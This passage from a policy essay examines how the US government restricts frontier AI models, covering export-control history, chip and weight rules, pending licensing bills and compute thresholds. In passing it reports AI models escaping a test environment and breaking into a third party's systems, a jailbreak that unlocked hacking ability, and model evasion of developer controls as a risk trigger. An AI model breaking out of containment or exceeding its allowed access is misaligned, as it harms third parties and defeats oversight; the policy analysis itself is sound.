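Officials had already influenced who could use Mythos without citing any export rule. In late April Anthropic proposed expanding Project Glasswing by about 70 organisations, to around 120. The White House opposed this, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials were worried about security and reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without slowing the government's own use.

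According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing power "is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government. The objection delayed the expansion by only about a month, and about 200 organisations had access from 2 June, more than Anthropic had first proposed. In raising computing power, the government was acting as a customer trying to protect its own supply, a concern that had little to do with foreign attackers. Because the process was informal, the government had no reason to keep that interest separate from security.

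OpenAI faced similar pressure after the June directive. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said that Lutnick, speaking with chief executive Sam Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI released it two days later to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected it might need to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

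CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. When Axios (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

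That is correct as a description of the order, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce disable a competitor's models. OpenAI cooperated and had a restricted launch for 13 days, while Anthropic, which by the administration's account refused a request, had its public model offline for 19 days. Two cases can't show how much the letter influenced OpenAI, especially since the company was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the directive. But they suggest that the power to send such a letter also affects companies that don't receive one.

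### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control software before. Its longest attempt concerned encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department regulated most strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as missiles. Companies could generally export mass-market encryption products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days by using idle computers to search the roughly 1.1 trillion possible values.

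In November 1996 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Clinton declared in the order that exports could harm national security even where similar products were available abroad, so foreign competition alone would not end the controls. Under the new policy, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

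The controls held back American products. Netscape, for example, offered foreign users a weaker version of its web browser. But the controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners, because anyone could copy the software and mathematicians everywhere knew the methods. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The rules exempted printed code, so his supporters later exported the program as books, which volunteers scanned back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

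Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also challenged the controls in court. A federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling when it decided to rehear the case. It never issued a new one, because the government changed the rules.

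Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the controls, and it accepted that national security might justify some of them. This is the only appeals ruling from the two cases that survived, and it does not establish that the government cannot restrict code, although people often cite the cases as proof of that.

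By then, Commerce had largely given up restricting encryption exports. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after one technical review. People who made their source code publicly available had only to notify the government. Foreign competition and the growth of online shopping, which needed secure payments everywhere, probably mattered more than the lawsuits. The weak export versions remained in some software for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers and servers use them.

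In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at Commerce in those years, lists encryption, satellites, night-vision equipment and semiconductors as cases in which strict controls encouraged foreign buyers to find other suppliers. He doubts that there is a right answer, and he doesn't conclude that the government should stop controlling technology, because selling it freely would let it reach China and Russia.

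### Intrusion software

Hacking tools are a closer match for what worried officials about Mythos. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its list. Intrusion software is code that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. The members wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

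BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers share exploits across borders so that software makers can repair flaws. Under the proposal, an American company might have needed a licence to tell one of its engineers in India about a flaw in its own product. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. BIS's revised rule, which has a broad exception for legitimate security work, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

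The controls started earlier in Europe, with mixed results. Italy's government gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence, then withdrew it in 2016 after leaked files showed sales to governments with poor human-rights records. The control worked only when officials were willing to refuse a company from their own country.

Spyware companies are easier to license than security researchers because they sell a recognisable product to a limited number of customers, mostly governments, while researchers exchange similar techniques informally every day. A frontier model combines both activities in one service. The flaw-finding that Amazon's jailbreak unlocked was just as hard to classify. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more ordinary programming work, which repeats the problem with the 2015 proposal on a small scale.

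### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the last full week of the Biden administration, in January 2025, BIS issued a rule that controlled both advanced chips and the weights of the most capable AI models. According to JD Supra, the weight controls applied only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which no model was known to have clearly passed at the time. Developers needed a licence to send controlled weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies.

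Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. The control was dropped mainly because the same rule limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy, which angered Nvidia and several foreign governments. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation.

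A control on weights would have had the firmest legal basis of the controls discussed here, because sending someone the weights transfers the technology itself. It would have given Commerce an established category for frontier models 13 months before the June directive. But it would not have affected Fable's ordinary foreign customers, who never receive the weights, so officials would still have needed another legal theory to restrict their use of the model.

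### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

For years, Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing time from data centres that someone else owned in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, even if they were going to an office elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig notes, but this rule did not stop companies from renting. In January 2026 BIS began to close this gap for some exports. Applicants for certain chip licences had to list remote users linked to China and seven other places, and show that the data centre would screen its customers, according to the Federal Register.

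A wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies from them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

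The rule avoids much of the legal problem with the June directive because officials do not have to argue that renting a computer is itself an export. It attaches the licence to the chip, a physical product that BIS clearly has power to control, and includes remote customers in the test for whether the chip's use is acceptable.

It is too early to tell whether the rule will work. Enforcement should be easier because chips are scarce and hard to copy, and a data centre can cut off a customer. A Chinese company might still hide behind a foreign subsidiary or a broker, so data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. BIS also has limited resources for checking compliance, and in July it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

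Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Reuters' report on CAISI's staff in October described a similar shift of AI expertise towards the White House. If this shift continues, BIS, the agency with the most experience of export controls, may have less influence over how the government applies them to AI.

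### Models served online

Export controls are easier to enforce on a model that stays on its developer's servers than on encryption software because, as with chips, foreigners cannot copy the model simply by using it. The developer can also turn it off. The June directive took full effect within hours, whereas no official in the 1990s could have recalled the encryption program PGP.

The directive was crude because Anthropic did not know who its users were. Screening customers, as the chip rules require, would let a developer cut off users in China while continuing to serve a hospital in Ohio. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by vetting security professionals since October. Checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be much harder and would intrude on their privacy. It therefore makes more sense to require identity checks only for the most dangerous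 abilities and leave the general version of a model open to everyone.

Even a perfectly enforced export control, like a review before release, only gains time until foreign developers catch up. Each ban also gives foreign customers a reason not to depend on American models. After the June directive, some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI.

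### Open weights

Export controls can do much less about a model that anyone can download. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, BIS could in principle require a licence to send them abroad. But the regulations generally exclude published software, so a developer could argue that publishing the weights exempts them. To control published weights, Commerce would need a special rule like the one it once had for encryption.

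Such a rule would revive the dispute over code as speech, and the developer's case would be weaker than Junger's. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers read it to learn and exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way, and the Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case said it was not holding that all software is expressive. But researchers do study and modify weights, and a court might treat publishing them as scientific communication.

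Once a model's weights are published, the comparison with PGP is almost exact. Copies are on computers around the world, and the government can't recall them by sending the developer a letter. An American rule also doesn't directly bind a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue for similar reasons that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The chip rules may slow the spread, because foreign developers need computing power to train their next models, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

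## The case for mandatory testing or approval

The White House considered a compulsory order before it settled on a voluntary one. In early May 2026, reporters learned that officials were discussing whether to require developers to submit new models for vetting before release. Kevin Hassett compared this plan to drug approval on Fox Business. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration, according to Görgen, and the May draft dropped compulsory vetting.

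Some of President Trump's allies wanted mandatory tests, which the draft order did not contain. Gizmodo reported that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders wrote to Trump urging him to sign the order and calling for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

The idea predates the dispute over Mythos. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before federal policy turned against regulation. In the previous U.S. Congress, a Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

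### Why supporters would not let developers refuse

The first argument for mandatory testing or approval is that a developer earns the revenue from a dangerous model, while much of the damage may fall on others, such as a bank or hospital that never bought it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill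 Switch' On Risky Systems*).

Supporters argue that the least careful developer is the most likely to refuse a voluntary review. The United States has only about five frontier labs, so a single refusal could leave the one that most needs review unexamined. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that only legislation could require them at every company.

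The record so far only partly supports mandatory testing or approval. Meta was slower than its rivals to agree to government testing. But according to the administration, the company that refused a request to pause a release in June was Anthropic, which had chosen to keep Mythos from the public. A developer may refuse because it is careless or because it thinks officials have misread the evidence, and officials have no good way to tell which if they can't test the model.

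The last step in the argument is about competition, which Mark Thomas also used to argue for a self-regulatory organization. Suppose two developers have models ready on the same day, and review and repairs take 60 days. If both wait, they launch together, but if only one waits, its rival has the market to itself for those 60 days. As long as an early launch is worth more than a clean review, each developer does better by skipping the review, whatever the other does. A mandatory rule would remove that choice, but only for companies that US law can reach, which is why opponents bring up China.

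Some companies have cooperated despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic were letting CAISI test their models long before Executive Order 14409, but those tests rarely threatened a launch date. Companies face the most pressure to refuse testing when a bad result would mean a long delay, which is also when a review is most useful.

### Reporting, testing and blocking

People often use "mandatory review" to mean any of several different rules. The table shows how each would apply to Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, which can shut down a common type of power-station controller.

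| Rule | What the developer must do | What officials can do about Heron | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Hand over its own test results, safety plans and accounts of incidents | Read them and ask questions | Heron goes on sale |
| Duty to be tested | Let outsiders examine the model | Find a danger that the developer missed or left out | Heron goes on sale |
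| Power to block | Obey an order to withhold or withdraw the model | Stop the release | Heron goes on sale |
| Licensing | Wait for permission | Refuse permission | Heron stays off the market |

A reporting requirement is the least burdensome of these rules, but a company can only report what it knows. OpenAI learned from the victim that its models had escaped a second time. Mandatory testing would give officials their own evidence, but the developer could still release the model after a bad result.

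A power to block models lets officials act on test results. Without testing, the power is dangerous because officials may have to rely on one alarming report, as the Commerce Department did with the June directive. Licensing shifts the burden of government delay to developers, who must wait for approval before releasing a model. If the responsible office is understaffed, licensing will keep some safe models off the market, while a power to block alone will let some dangerous ones through.

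### The three bills

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
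|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who must submit, and when | In the July version, the rules covered any company that had begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers of advanced models, before release | Frontier developers, before internal use as well as release |
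| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Who decides | The Commerce regulator, which could block a dangerous model | The Commerce regulator, which would have to approve each release | The Commerce Secretary, who could block a model |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval required | Set by the government |

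Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive. It grew out of a nearly 300-page discussion draft that she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November. The July version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation. The compute threshold comes from the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which counted compute used for later substantial modifications as well as for the original training run.

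Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 supports their view, although the White House denied that the company had needed permission. Schiff's bill would remove that ambiguity by requiring developers to apply for a licence.

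An approval requirement that applies only to release would not have covered the July break-ins. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses this more directly because it would have evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. An evaluator's own test could still go wrong, as Irregular's did, so the rules would have to cover how both developers and evaluators isolate a model.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover break-ins that nobody intended, which existing computer-intrusion law does not. Hugging Face could presumably seek compensation under the new rule without proving that anyone at OpenAI had meant to attack it.

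SAFE goes further than the other two bills in controlling the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people directing the work. Such a rule goes far beyond testing, so Koonin's objection to controlling development applies fully here, though it applied only weakly to a review before release.

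On 19 November, the sponsors published an outline that would create civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs said Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". A president can use an executive order to ask for such a promise, but without a statute behind it, the order cannot fine a developer for refusing a test or make it compensate people it harms. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

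### How soon the rules would apply

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace Neil Chilson counted in the spring, six releases every three months, companies would release about 36 models in that time. If hacking ability kept to the AI Security Institute's February trend, models could complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by the time the standards applied. Until then, officials using the emergency power would have no mandatory test results to rely on.

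Trahan's July version set a much shorter deadline of 180 days for writing the rules. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill created in a single line of its definitions. An official who must first hire a staff is unlikely to produce a complete set of rules in six months. A more realistic schedule might begin with duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents, and add testing as the evaluators arrive.

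### After the November elections

The bills had poor prospects before the midterms. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Proposals for stronger federal powers also tended to limit the states. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

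Democrats then won control of both chambers. None of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The election probably explains some of the shift, because Democrats no longer need to offer Republicans an override to get a bill through committee. But it isn't purely partisan, since Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE, said she wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

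From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Democrats will have to start again. They will also need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and, if Trump vetoes a bill, to reach the two-thirds in each chamber required to override him. SAFE has one Republican backer. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

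Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. She may prefer it to Schiff's bill. The administration has meanwhile moved somewhat towards outside checks. In early December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

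### The comparison with drug approval

Hassett's comparison is useful because drug approval is the best-known American system that keeps a product off the market until the government approves it. The strongest case for it is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, around 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly declined to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The manufacturer had to satisfy her that the drug was safe, so she could refuse approval without proving it was dangerous. Supporters of AI licensing want to put the same burden on developers.

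The May draft would have created something very different from the FDA. As Görgen points out, the FDA is a civilian agency that Congress created. It lets the public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The NSA works in secret and answers mainly to congressional committees. All three bills partly meet this objection by putting the new regulator in a civilian department, but the most important findings about hacking would probably remain classified.

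The evidence would differ too. In a typical late-stage drug trial, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, then compare the outcomes. This measures benefits and harms in people like those who will take the drug. A model evaluation usually measures what the model can do in an artificial setting. The Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, for example, doesn't show how many attacks would follow a public release, or how many flaws defenders would repair first.

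Researchers could get closer to a trial by studying people who use the model. Suppose they ask 200 volunteers to break into a practice network, half using Heron and half using ordinary tools. If 30 succeed with Heron and 10 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31 points. A regulator would learn more from this result than from Heron's score on a benchmark. But the study would not show how many people would attack a real network, and real attackers would keep looking for new ways around the safeguards after it ended.

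A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, while developers often change their models and safeguards. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test. Developers might put off fixes if every change required another review, but if none did, a company could get a version with strict safeguards approved and loosen them the following week.

Delay does harm in both fields. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months and on priority drugs within six. If a safe drug would save 1,200 lives a year, 1,000 people whom it would have saved die during a ten-month review. Those patients are harder to identify than the victims of a drug that the agency should have refused, so reviewers have more reason to be slow than quick. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law, which required companies to prove that drugs worked, had cut the number of new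 drugs each year by more than half. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

A ten-month wait would be even less workable for AI, because a model might be out of date before regulators reached a decision. Much of the lost benefit would be in security, where defenders would go without a better tool for finding flaws. Regulators could reduce this loss by letting trusted partners use a model during its review, much as the FDA lets some seriously ill patients take drugs it has not yet approved. Ordinary programmers and researchers would still have to wait.

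### Staff, triggers and the power to refuse

The most practical objection to mandatory approval is that the government lacks the people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. Without enough evaluators, officials would either make developers wait or approve models they had barely examined. CAISI's unsettled leadership adds to the problem.

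Supporters can reply that there are few developers. The institute itself suggests that, with roughly five labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Congress could also make developers pay for reviews. Drug companies have paid such fees since 1992, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and reach decisions sooner. Developers would have to pay whether or not their model was approved, or the regulator would have a financial reason to approve it.

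Another objection is that nobody has defined clearly enough what should trigger a block. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but companies also need to know what evidence would justify it, who can order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Jacobs's phrase, "serious and immediate danger", leaves a great deal to the discretion of the official in charge.

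Anthropic has drafted a bill with a more precise test for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

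These numbers are less precise than they look. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that criminals will use Heron to cause a $30 billion blackout. The possible damage is thirty times the limit, but the expected damage is $600 million, which is below it. The word "imminent" makes it even harder to block a release, because there may be no known attacker or plan beforehand. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic described its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June, the month of the Commerce Department's directive. A developer with that experience has good reason to want a high bar, but if the bar is this high, officials could do little with the test results they had required.

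Officials could also use a licensing power to punish a company they disliked. The administration's disputes with Anthropic make this a serious worry. Supporters answer that officials already have this influence, and that a statute could make them give reasons, meet deadlines and face an appeal. The SAFE sponsors promise due process. A right of appeal would do little to help a developer without a short deadline, because competitors might already have overtaken its model if it took six months to win in court.

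Approval might also make developers less careful if they could cite it as a defence when something went wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for enforcing the other duties. Congress would still have to define what a developer should have done to prevent the harm. If the standard is too vague, developers and their insurers cannot predict what they will owe. If the law treats passing the government's tests as sufficient, developers have little reason to look for dangers the tests do not cover.

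## Which models an order should cover, and what should trigger review

Every option, from voluntary access to licensing, needs a rule for telling frontier models apart from the many thousands of smaller ones published each year and, separately, an event that starts the review. Executive Order 14409 selects models by their hacking ability but gives the government its 30 days of access before a release to trusted partners, so a model could be over the NSA's threshold for months without any such release.

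Officials can select models by the computing used to train them, by what they can do in tests, by the size of the company that builds them, or one at a time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any threshold is imperfect because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sharply divides companies into those with duties and those without. Lawmakers therefore have to settle for a measure that roughly tracks the danger. In practice, most rules combine two or more of these methods.

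| Rule | Which models it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | Models as capable as the most advanced ones, which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or models the European Commission designates | Evaluations, incident reports and security measures |
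| California's 2025 law | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety information and incident reports |
| Thomas's proposed SRO | 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, plus individual designation | Compulsory membership for the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The developer may offer early access |

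The tenfold gap between the European and American lines greatly affects how many models are covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to be over the European line of 10<sup>25</sup>, and no known model was over the American line of 10<sup>26</sup>. By July 2026, Thomas counted a handful of models on the market above the American line. Biden's order also set a lower line, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a compute threshold can vary with the danger lawmakers have in mind.

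### Counting the operations

Compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the regular relationship that researchers have found between the computing used to train a model and how well it performs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to apply the EU's line. For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

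C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of training operations, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the next token, then about four more operations to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P should be the number of active parameters.

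Here is the calculation for two invented models. The last row assumes the developer has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
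| Compared with the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 times the line | 60% of the line |
| Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.2 times the line | 6% of the line |
| Training time | 69 days | 3.5 days |

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Officials can also check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran, which a cloud provider would know. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year.

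The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure for the larger model could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator using the American threshold could not be sure that the model exceeded it. Outsiders know even less, because they can count the parameters of an open-weight model but only the developer knows how many tokens it was trained on.

### How a capable model can stay under the line

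According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run over many small clusters. The second is already doubtful because there are several ways to get more ability out of less training.

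One is distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model can inherit much of the larger one's performance. Suppose the larger model in the table writes all 10 trillion tokens that the smaller one learns from. The Commission leaves the 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that trained the larger model out of the smaller model's total, but it counts the operations used to write the text if the developer keeps that text private, including any text the developer later discards. Writing takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in all. This raises the smaller model's total to 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the EU's threshold but far below 10<sup>26</sup>.

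A developer could easily get back under the EU's threshold by having the larger model write only 1 trillion of the tokens and using ordinary text for the rest, which would bring the total to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Commission also doesn't count the computing used to generate publicly accessible text, so a company could train on another developer's published outputs without counting the computing that produced them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten, and suggest that regulators adjust for this. With that adjustment, the smaller model would count as 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still below the American threshold.

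Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Biden's order did not make clear whether this extra training counted toward its threshold. California's law counts it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law adds the operations used in fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to those used in the original run. A model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its main run and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in reinforcement learning is therefore over California's threshold, but its developer could have argued that Biden's order did not apply.

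Counting every operation doesn't fully solve the problem, because a little training can greatly improve one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much computing as the original training. They would count fine-tuning only above 15%. That threshold may be reasonable for general ability, but a developer could train a model on hacking exercises with far less computing and still make it much better at hacking.

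In a third technique, model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained network and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of training operations. A model that would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train from scratch would need between 0.29 and 0.96 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so even the smallest saving would put it below the American threshold if the rule ignored the original network's training. The Commission closes this gap by counting the training of any weights that a developer builds on.

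The hardest gap to close is inference, the computing a model uses to answer a request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no duty on inference in Biden's order, the EU law or Britain's emerging rules. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference computing typically cuts the training computing needed by a factor of about 100. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $1 to $10. Few people would pay that for routine work, but a criminal attacking a bank might.

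*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. A developer can't do this in advance because it doesn't know how much inference compute its users will use on each request, but testers can run the same model with different amounts and compare the results. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen, and Thomas would start with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and let the SRO's supervisor replace it with a capability test later. For hacking, this suggests using compute to decide which developers must run tests, then choosing models for review based on the results.

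### Turning a hacking test into a threshold

A capability threshold is harder to set than a compute threshold because officials first have to build the test. Executive Order 14409 leaves this work to a classified process, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Published tests show what the NSA has to decide.

A separate threshold for each kind of attack would be safer than one based on an average score, which could miss a model with one very dangerous skill. Writing exploits for a browser, taking over a company network and disabling a power-station controller require different skills. Heron, the hypothetical model that can shut down a common type of controller, might do poorly on a test made up of browser flaws. The AI Security Institute used both short tasks and a whole simulated network, because a model that can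 do each step of an attack may still fail to connect them.

Test results also depend on the tools and time a model is given. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code and a working copy of each program, but an attacker targeting a bank's private software would probably have neither. A model will look weaker than it is if it can't run code, or if it is stopped after an hour when real attackers could run it for a week. If the NSA allows too little time or too few tools, it will approve models that a well-equipped criminal could use to do much more than its tests showed.

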